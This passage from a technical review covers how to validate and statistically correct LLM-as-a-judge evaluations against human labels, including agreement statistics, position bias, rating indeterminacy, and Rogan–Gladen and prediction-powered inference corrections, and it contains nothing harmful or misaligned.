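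A team that wants to know which prompt makes its judge most accurate needs to run several prompts on the same gold-labelled answers. If it is also choosing between judges, it has to do this for every combination of judge and prompt it might use.

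## Studies that compare judges with human labels

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of judges with reference labels so far. It covers 21 judge models from nine providers, with about 541,000 verdicts on three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs of answers with human preferences, including ties. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs whose labels reflect objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

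All 21 judges received the same pairwise template at temperature zero, and the table gives the range of their results. "Exact match" is percent agreement, and on MT-Bench it excludes pairs that the human called a tie.

| Benchmark | Exact match | Cohen's kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
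| RewardBench | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues call the gap between the two statistics "kappa deflation" and treat it as their main finding. They attribute it to luck. MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie), so they put chance agreement at about one third, and they write that exact match of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But the formula gives a different answer:

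$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78.$$

Chance agreement would have to be 71% to bring 85% down to 0.48, and three balanced labels can't produce that.

The more likely explanation is that the two statistics cover different items. The appendix confirms that exact match excludes human ties, but it gives only the standard two-rater formula for kappa, so it is unclear whether kappa excludes them too. If it did, and A and B were equally common, chance agreement would be one half and kappa would be about 0.70. If kappa instead covers every pair and chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 means that the judge agrees with people on about 65% of pairs. This would happen if, for example, people called 23% of the pairs ties and the judge always named a winner.

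Two other results fit this reading. Zheng and colleagues reported 66% agreement for GPT-4 with ties counted, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the ordinary chance correction accounts for almost the whole gap between exact match and kappa. GPT-5.4 had an exact match of 0.940 there, which gives an expected kappa of 0.88 if chance agreement is one half. The reported kappa is 0.879.

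About 20 of the 37 points between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 probably come from including ties, and the other 17 from correcting for chance. Most of the drop would then reflect judges picking a winner where people saw no difference, or calling a tie where people preferred one answer. A team choosing a judge only to identify clear wins could reasonably ignore ties and use the 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.70.

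Norman and colleagues also write that the size of the overstatement depends on the benchmark and not on the judge. Rearranging the formula for kappa shows otherwise:

$$p_o - \kappa = (1 - p_o)\,\frac{p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

With chance agreement at one half, the gap between percent agreement and kappa equals the judge's error rate. On JudgeBench, the gap ranged from 8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 38.5 points for Mixtral 8x22B. The fact that every judge has a gap is also unsurprising, because kappa is below percent agreement for any imperfect judge whenever chance agreement is above zero.

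The advice to report kappa is still sound, but kappa can also mislead. The standard RewardBench loader always puts the chosen answer in position A. A judge that is right on 95% of these pairs picks A 95% of the time, so chance agreement is also 95% and kappa is zero. For this reason, Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas of at most 0.05 on RewardBench. Once they randomized the positions, the lowest kappa was 0.62.

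### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Eleven judges' ranks differed by at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark.

Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges differ by less than one point of kappa on average, while the sampling error in a single kappa is about 1.5 points for a set that size. Only 3.3 points separate the fifth judge from the sixteenth. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell which MT-Bench ranks would hold for a new sample of questions. The differences on JudgeBench are much larger. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.28, a gap that 350 items are more than enough to detect.

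The rest of the variation in judges' results probably arises because the benchmarks measure different things. MT-Bench labels record which answer people preferred, and JudgeBench labels record which answer is correct. A judge that predicts people's preferences well can still be poor at checking a proof. A judge can also do well on a benchmark for the wrong reason if surface features such as length or formatting predict the labels.

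Even with a shared template, the comparison also depends on the prompting protocol. To keep the judges comparable, Norman and colleagues suppressed the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering, but the settings differed by provider. GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a budget of 128 tokens, and the appendix lists no suppression for MiniMax M2.7. These settings could matter a great deal on pairs where the judge has to work out which solution is right. The JudgeBench kappas of 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro were measured with these settings and may not hold for a developer who leaves reasoning on.

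### Repeatable verdicts that depend on position

Norman and colleagues also repeated the measurements on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, with three to five runs per item and both orders of the answers. A judge that ignores position should therefore pick the answer in position A half the time, and they define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to position A. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 across runs, but also the worst position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

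The paper calls this the consistency–bias paradox, although generalizability theory predicts it. The paper is useful for its evidence that the problem occurs in widely used models and that a reliability figure above 0.98 did not reveal it.

Their bias statistic can understate the effect of order, though, because a judge's preference for the first answer on some items cancels its preference for the second on others. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 on MT-Bench, but 18% of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, almost the same as Qwen 3 8B's 19%. Some of those changes are ordinary variation between runs, since MiniMax M2.7 was also the least repeatable judge.

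Flip rates also depend on the benchmark. The average rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, flipped slightly less often on JudgeBench.

The study found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Norman and colleagues take this as a sign that verbosity bias has shrunk since 2023, but caution that they used one rubric and one definition. That definition also doesn't separate length from quality. If longer answers are better on average, a fair judge's verdicts should correlate with length, and a correlation of zero could even mean a bias against long answers. Separating the two requires changing the length of an answer while keeping its quality the same.

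From these results Norman and colleagues derive a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" with five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside any exact-match figure, and treat it as the headline number.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature zero, with caching disabled so that each run is a new one.
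4. Use at least two benchmarks, one labelled for preference and one for correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

All five steps take little effort and are worth doing. The second should include the flip rate, and the cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.10 are conventions without a derivation. More importantly, no step varies the prompt or uses labels from the task the judge will perform. A judge could therefore complete all five steps on public benchmarks with one prompt template and then be used to grade medical advice with another.

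### Items with more than one defensible label

On MT-Bench, the judges exactly matched human labels 79% to 85% of the time, close to the 81% rate at which people agreed with each other in the original study. When people disagree this often, a judge that matches one person's label will often contradict another's. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from questions that have more than one reasonable answer.

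Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which a rater could defend more than one label, which they call indeterminate. Most rating tasks use forced choice, which makes the rater pick a single label. The researcher then combines the picks into one gold label, usually by majority, and both steps discard information.

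Suppose raters label replies as toxic or not toxic. Everyone agrees that reply 1 is harmless. Reply 2 uses a slang word that is an insult in some groups and affectionate in others, and half the raters could defend either label. If raters pick "not toxic" when in doubt, both replies get a unanimous gold label of "not toxic", and the labels no longer distinguish the clear case from the ambiguous one.

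Suppose judge A accepts the same labels as people do, but picks "toxic" when it accepts both. Judge B never accepts "toxic" for either reply. On reply 2, judge A matches the gold label half the time and judge B every time, so B ranks first under forced choice. But if the developer wants to block any reply that at least 30% of raters could call toxic, reply 2 should be blocked, and only judge A ever accepts "toxic" as a label for it.

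Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a *response set*, meaning every label they consider reasonable. For each item, they record the share of raters whose set includes each label. In the example, the human shares for reply 2 are 0.5 for "toxic" and 1.0 for "not toxic". They then score a judge by the squared distance between its shares and the human ones. Judge A's distance is zero and judge B's is 0.5² = 0.25, so the score ranks them correctly.

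One study compared two kinds of ratings for selecting an LLM judge: forced choices, where the rater picks a single option, and response sets, where the rater picks every option that could reasonably apply. It tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and summary quality. Each judge gave both kinds of ratings, ten times per item. The study then picked the best judge according to various agreement statistics and measured how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property is. Judges selected by the standard forced-choice approach performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

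The 31% is a maximum, and it comes from partly simulated data. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this probability over the wide range they observed in the judges, which for the fluency of summaries ran from about 0.1 for one judge to 0.53 for another. The experiment shows that forced choice can lead to picking the wrong judge under plausible conditions, but how often this happens depends on which labels real raters would have accepted.

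Teams don't always need response sets. One forced-choice method did almost as well up to a probability of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. It keeps the full distribution of human labels for each item, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", and measures how much the judge's distribution differs from it. For existing data, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings on 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

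The best remedy is to remove the ambiguity from the task, for example by adding a "maybe" or "tie" option and defining exactly when to use it. This won't help where the ambiguity is what the developer wants to measure. It also changes the rubric, so the old human labels no longer match the judge's task.

### Putting the judge and a person on equal terms

When people disagree, a judge's agreement with a gold label means little unless we know how well a person would agree with it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that the usual way of comparing judges with people favours the judge. Researchers often compare the judge's agreement with the pooled label, which is the mean or median of several people's ratings, to individual people's agreement with each other. Pooling removes much of the noise in individual ratings, so the judge is measured against a less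 noisy label than the people are.

A hypothetical example shows the size of this advantage. Suppose each of six people gives a rating equal to the true quality plus random noise, and the noise has the same variance as the quality. Two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.50. A judge with as much noise as a person has a correlation of 0.65 with the average of all six, so it wrongly appears better than a person.

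He and colleagues therefore hold out each person in turn and compare that person's ratings with the median of the others. Let $\alpha_{HH}$ be Krippendorff's alpha among the people, $\alpha_{JM}$ the alpha between the judge and the pooled median, and $\alpha_{\text{ref}}$ the alpha between held-out people and the median of the rest. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = \alpha_{HH} - \alpha_{JM}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{matched}} = \alpha_{\text{ref}} - \alpha_{JM}.$$

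In the invented example, the held-out person's ratings have a correlation of about 0.65 with the average of the other five people's, so the judge's lead almost disappears. A small lead remains because the judge is compared with an average of six ratings instead of five.

The *pairwise gap* uses no pooling and treats the judge as one more rater. It is the average agreement between two people minus the judge's average agreement with each person. All three gaps are negative when the judge's agreement is higher than the human raters'.

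He et al. applied these measures to three software-engineering benchmarks, using the judge that each original study had reported as best. People had rated summaries of code (three raters per item), the messages programmers write to describe a change (six raters), and the readability of code (nine raters). The table shows some of the results.

| Ratings | Judge | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
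|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | GPT-4-turbo | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.25 |
| Summary content, Python | GPT-4-turbo | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Message describes the change | GPT-4 | +0.16 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Message explains the reason | GPT-4 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Readability | Mistral Large | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.07 |

In the last two rows, the judge does better than people on the raw comparison and worse on both of the fairer ones. The readability differences are small enough to be chance, but chance doesn't explain the change of sign, which comes from replacing the human baseline of 0.23 with one of 0.40 while the judge's score stays at 0.28.

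Averages over a whole benchmark also don't show which items raters disagree on. All six raters agreed on the score for describing the change for only 8.5% of the messages, and their scores differed by at least two points for 45%. On the contested items alone, the judges often seem to do better than people. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label for content was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the people was close to zero. The matched gap was −0.43 in both programming languages.

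The judge leads because the researcher selected items on which the raters disagreed, which guarantees low agreement among those raters. The judge played no part in the selection, so its agreement with them isn't lowered in the same way. The researcher and his colleagues checked this by putting a person in the judge's place and using only the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested. The person led by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones. GPT-4-turbo's lead over those two raters on the same items was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30, so this comparison makes an ordinary human rater look even more "superhuman" than the model.

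Splitting the six-rater panel allowed a cleaner check, in which three people decided which messages were contested and the other three provided the ratings. On messages contested for how well they explained the reason, GPT-4's lead fell from a raw 0.24 to 0.06 with the matched baseline and 0.03 with the split panel.

He and colleagues also ran three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and found no consistent improvement. Each beat the original judge's agreement with the pooled label in at most four of nine comparisons. They conclude that stronger models don't reliably close the gap with people, but the design doesn't fully support this because they reused the published prompts word for word. The original studies had reported those configurations as the best for the older judges, so the result applies to new models with prompts selected for old ones. Alpha also counts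 a judge as disagreeing if it ranks answers in the same order as people but scores every one lower, and a change to the rubric might correct those low scores.

He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement. It is 0 for a scorer that draws ratings at random from the overall distribution of human ratings, and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual people as they are to each other. Items count more when people agree on them. GPT-4 scored 0.75 when judging whether messages described the change and 0.87 when judging whether they explained the reason for it. On readability, a system that combines several judging agents scored 1.13, meaning its ratings were closer to people's than people's were to each other. A judge can achieve this by always giving middling scores, and He and colleagues warn against reading a score above 1 as better judgment.

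### A test for replacing annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can replace a team's human annotators. Like the matched gap, the test holds out each person in turn, but it compares the judge and that person item by item.

1. At least three people label the same sample of items, and so does the judge.
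2. The team sets one person aside, say Ann. For each item it calculates the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as Ann, and the share who gave the same label as the judge. For numerical ratings it uses distance instead.
3. The judge gets a win on an item if its share is at least as high as Ann's. Ann gets one if hers is at least as high as the judge's, so both win when they are level. Averaging over the items gives a win rate for each.
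4. A significance test checks whether the judge's win rate is above Ann's minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$. The allowance reflects the savings in time and money from using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts and 0.1 if they are crowd workers, who cost less to keep.
5. The team repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

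Suppose there are 100 items. Ann and the judge tie on 70, Ann is closer to the others on 18, and the judge is closer on 12. Ties count for both, so Ann's win rate is 0.88 and the judge's is 0.82. If Ann is an expert, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the judge has to exceed 0.68. The evidence that it does is strong (p is about 0.006). If Ann is a crowd worker, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the judge has to exceed 0.78, and 100 items are too few to be confident that it does (p is about 0.23). Because the judge can pass or fail on the same verdicts depending on $\varepsilon$, which is a decision about costs, a team should fix $\varepsilon$ before looking at the results.

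The test needs far fewer labels than a large benchmark, and it has an explicit rule for deciding whether the judge is good enough, which a kappa of 0.5 alone does not provide. But it uses the human labels as the standard, so a judge that shares the annotators' mistakes will do well. It also assumes that the sampled items resemble those the judge will evaluate, that the annotators resemble the people the judge would replace, and that they labelled independently. If they saw the judge's verdict first, their agreement with it would be very weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

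Careless annotators make the test easier to pass, because each of them is easier to beat. So does having far more items with one label than the other. Suppose 10% of items deserve to fail, and each of three annotators independently labels 90% of items correctly. A judge that labels every item a pass catches no failures, but it does exactly as well overall as the held-out annotator, coming out ahead on 7.4% of items, behind on 7.4%, and level on the rest. With enough items, it would pass the test even with the stricter allowance of 0.1.

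### Balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for a statistic that exposes such a judge. Let $t_P$ be the true-pass rate, the share of truly passing items that the judge passes, and $t_F$ the true-fail rate, the share of truly failing items that it fails. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and Youden's $J$, a statistic from medical testing, is the same information on another scale:

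$$\text{BA} = \frac{t_P + t_F}{2}, \qquad J = t_P + t_F - 1 = 2\,\text{BA} - 1.$$

A judge that passes everything has a true-pass rate of 1 and a true-fail rate of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its $J$ is 0, whatever share of the items humans labeled as passes.

Their main argument concerns the use of judges to compare models. If a share $\pi$ of a model's answers truly pass, the judge will report a pass rate of

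$$q = \pi t_P + (1 - \pi)(1 - t_F) = (1 - t_F) + J\pi.$$

Subtracting one model's result from another's cancels the first term, so the reported difference is $J$ times the true difference. A judge with a $J$ of 0.3 shrinks every difference between models to 30% of its true size.

Percent agreement can therefore lead to choosing the wrong judge. The judge in the invented table of 100 items near the start agreed with the human on 85% of items, with a true-pass rate of 94% and a true-fail rate of 33%. A judge that got 80% of both the passes and the fails right would agree on only 80% of items, but it would catch far more of the fails.

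| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement on those items | 85% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | 80% |
| $J$ | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Reported pass rate, model with 90% true passes | 91% | 74% |
| Reported pass rate, model with 80% true passes | 89% | 68% |
| Reported difference (true difference: 10 points) | 2.7 points | 6.0 points |

The second judge is better for deciding which model is ahead. With 1,000 answers from each model, the difference between their pass rates is about 3.0 standard errors from zero under this judge, compared with 2.0 under the first. But the second judge's pass rates are far too low, while the first judge's rate for the better model is nearly right because its two kinds of error happen to cancel. A team that wants to know the actual pass rate would have to correct the judge's score using the team's labelled items.

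Kappa falls between the two statistics. It equals $J$ when half the gold labels are passes. If only 1% of the items were failures, the first judge's kappa would drop to 0.08, but its $J$ would still be 0.27 because its accuracy on each kind of item would be unchanged.

Balanced accuracy relies on a cancellation that works only if the judge has the same error rates on both models. A judge that is more lenient toward one model's style will distort the comparison, however high its $J$. Balanced accuracy also weights false alarms and misses equally, while a safety team might accept ten false alarms to avoid missing one harmful reply. It applies directly only to two labels, so it doesn't show how to handle the ties in MT-Bench.

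Balanced accuracy also depends heavily on the rarer label. The first judge correctly identified 5 of 15 failing items, which gives a true-fail rate of 33% with a 95% interval from about 15% to 58%. More passing items wouldn't narrow that interval, so the team would do better to look for more failures. Adding them won't bias balanced accuracy, provided they are as hard to spot as the failures that occur in use.

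## Correcting judged scores with a small human-labelled sample

A judge's error rates determine how far its reported pass rate is from the true one, so a team that knows the error rates can calculate the true pass rate from the reported one. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

As shown above, a judge with true-pass rate $t_P$, true-fail rate $t_F$ and $J = t_P + t_F - 1$ reports a pass rate $q$ that depends on the true pass rate $\pi$:

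$$q = (1 - t_F) + J\pi.$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on screening tests:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q + t_F - 1}{t_P + t_F - 1}.$$

The judge above marked 80% of passes and 80% of fails correctly and produced a pass rate of 74%. The correction gives (0.74 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60 = 0.90, which is the model's true pass rate.

The formula divides by $J$, so it fails when $J$ is zero, which happens when the judge passes good and bad answers equally often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge performs better than chance. Dividing by a small positive $J$ magnifies any error in the inputs. If $J$ is 0.2, a one-point error in the judged pass rate becomes a five-point error in the estimate. The estimate can even be negative if the judged pass rate is lower than the judge's pass rate on bad answers.

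Negative estimates are a particular risk when the property is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from different peer reviewers, which GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 5% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%. But three errors on 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, and any rate above 5% would make the corrected estimate negative.

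The correction also depends on which system's answers the judge is grading. Suppose a judge passes 70% of the answers from each of two systems, X and Y, and has a true-pass rate of 0.95 on both. Its true-fail rate is 0.80 on X but 0.60 on Y, perhaps because Y's mistakes are more plausible.

$$\hat\pi_X = \frac{0.70 + 0.80 - 1}{0.95 + 0.80 - 1} = 66.7\%, \qquad \hat\pi_Y = \frac{0.70 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = 54.5\%.$$

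The judge gives X and Y the same score, but X is 12 points better. A team that measured the judge's error rates on X and reused them for Y would get a corrected score of 66.7% for both.

Judges often have a lower true-fail rate than true-pass rate. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test of 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 buggy student programs. Their true-pass rate was above 96%, but they were poor at identifying incorrect feedback.

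### How many labels the correction needs

In practice a team has to estimate $t_P$ and $t_F$ by running the judge on answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With $n$ judged answers, $m_P$ labelled passes and $m_F$ labelled fails, the variance of the estimate is approximately

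$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{t_F(1-t_F)}{m_F} + \pi^2\,\frac{t_P(1-t_P)}{m_P}\right].$$

For system X, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval is 66.7% plus or minus 6.4 points. Judging an unlimited number of answers would narrow it only to plus or minus 5.2 points, because the uncertainty about the error rates would remain. An interval that ignores the judge's errors is narrower, at 70% plus or minus 2.8 points, but it excludes the true value.

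Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The judge has a true-pass rate of 0.9 and a true-fail rate of 0.7, and passes 30% of answers. This case is unusually easy because the corrected estimate is exactly zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge passed 50% of answers, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points would take nearly 900.

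They also tested the intervals on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For each of six chatbots, they used a random 10% of the labelled comparisons to estimate the error rates and the other 90% to test the result, and repeated this 100 times. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials.

Estimates this imprecise can rank models worse than the raw verdicts do. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates put all six chatbots in the right order in 86% of trials, but the corrected ones did so in only 46%. Correction did help when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, raising the share of trials with the right order from 0% to 37%. With 40% of the data labelled, it also helped GPT-4.1, raising that share from 61% to 75%.

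A team with human labels could also ignore the judge and report the pass rate among the labelled answers. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than this simpler one, assuming unlimited judged answers. If the judge's true-pass and true-fail rates are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the pass rate being estimated must be near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

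### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen method uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation, their pass rate is also informative, but the method does not use it. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of such a sample.

Let $Z$ be the judge's verdict on an answer and $Y$ the human label, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The team has verdicts on $n$ answers, and both verdicts and labels on a separate random sample of $m$. The estimate is the judge's average plus the average difference between human and judge:

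$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (Y_j - Z_j).$$

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 1,000 answers. On 200 other answers, the judge passes 142 and people pass 134. The human pass rate is 4 points lower on those 200, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 is 66%.

The method needs no error rates. On average the first term equals $q$ and the second equals $\pi - q$, so the sum equals $\pi$ however bad the judge is. The judge's quality affects only the variance:

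$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{d - (\pi - q)^2}{m},$$

where $d$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the human disagree. An accurate judge makes the second term small. An inaccurate one makes it large, possibly larger than the variance of the human labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of that loss by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\pi_{\lambda} = \bar Y_{m} + \lambda\,(\bar Z_{n} - \bar Z_{m}).$$

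Here $\bar Y_m$ and $\bar Z_m$ are the human and judge averages on the labelled sample, and $\bar Z_n$ is the judge's average on the rest. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The software picks the weight that minimises the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near 0.

The table gives the half-widths of 95% intervals, in points, calculated with the large-sample formulas. It covers systems X and Y and a poor judge that gets only 60% of passes and 60% of fails right. Each case has 1,000 judged answers and 200 randomly chosen labelled ones.

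| Case | True pass rate | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 66.7% | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| System Y | 54.5% | 6.9 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Poor judge | 66.7% | 6.5 | 37.3 | 9.1 | 6.4 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats chance. It also proves that, for pass-or-fail labels, no well-behaved estimator is more precise in large samples than PPI++ with the best weight. PPI works unchanged on scores from 1 to 10. Rogan–Gladen can handle several categories, but it needs an error rate for every pair of categories and enough labels in each category to estimate those rates.

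Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes. They treated a random 10% of these as labelled and repeated the split 1,000 times. In some cases, nominal 90% intervals around the raw judged win rate never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost uninformative.

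These judges were weak, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. The standard formula gives a 90% interval about 25 points wide for 45 human labels alone. PPI++ made the judged scores valid in this test, but a team could have done at least as well using only the human labels.

How much a judge helps depends on $\rho$, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the factor by which PPI++ multiplies the value of each label as

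$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2(1 - m/N)},$$

where $N$ is the total number of answers, labelled or not. For system X, $\rho^2$ is 0.60, so 200 labels do the work of about 400. For the poor judge it is 0.04, and they do the work of 206. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software also refuses to report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, because the method is unreliable with so few.

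Judge scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated experiments in which two conditions were truly equal but the judge was biased, and counted how often a significance test on the raw scores found a difference. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range many researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge's scores have little random noise. With PPI, the false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%, provided the labelled items were a random sample.

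### Reusing error rates from another system

Labelling a fresh sample for every model is expensive, so teams are strongly tempted to reuse old labels. PPI is not generally valid with reused labels, because the average difference between human and judge depends on how many answers truly pass. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones, on a test set where half the answers were correct. If the labelled sample comes from a set where 75% are correct, its human and judged pass rates are both 75%. PPI then makes no correction and gives an estimate of 60% for the test set. Rogan–Gladen recovers the true 50%, because the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets.

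That advantage disappears if the error rates change too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the resulting error. If a team corrects system Y with rates measured on system X, the estimate for Y is wrong by

$$\frac{\pi_Y\,(t_{P,Y} - t_{P,X}) - (1 - \pi_Y)(t_{F,Y} - t_{F,X})}{J_X}.$$

In the example above, this is 0.455 × 0.20/0.75, or 12 points. More labels from X would not reduce it.

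Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 717 biology questions. A judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge accepted only 75% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 99% of Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
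|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Reusing Qwen's error rates made a wrong result much worse and still produced an interval that looked conclusive. PPI++ got the direction right with the same total number of labels, but its interval also did not contain the true lead. Fiedler attributes this to the judge's poor quality. But all the estimates used one random split of the questions, so an unlucky draw of labelled questions may be responsible.

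Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A large difference is a good reason not to share error rates between models, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet correcting both with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

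Reusing a judge's old error rates to correct new scores can make a comparison less accurate, even between successive versions of one product. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 real software bugs. Three judges saw only the bug report and the fix, while the software's tests showed whether each fix worked. The judges' raw verdicts misjudged the difference between versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's scores with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points.

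One cause is that the judges were more likely to accept failed fixes written by more capable agents. Suppose two versions of an agent both succeed 60% of the time, and the judge's true-pass rate is 0.95 for both, but its true-fail rate drops from 0.80 for the first to 0.70 for the second. The judged scores then show a 4-point improvement that doesn't exist, and correcting them with the old rates enlarges it to 5.3 points. Noise also contributed to Li's result. In a quarter of the resampled datasets, $J$ was zero or negative for at least one judge and pair, so the correction was undefined.

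Li's remedy is to label the current outputs of both versions on the same tasks and apply PPI to the differences. The judge helps only slightly because two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, leaving little difference to predict. With 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the interval by 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would.

### Errors that remain after correction

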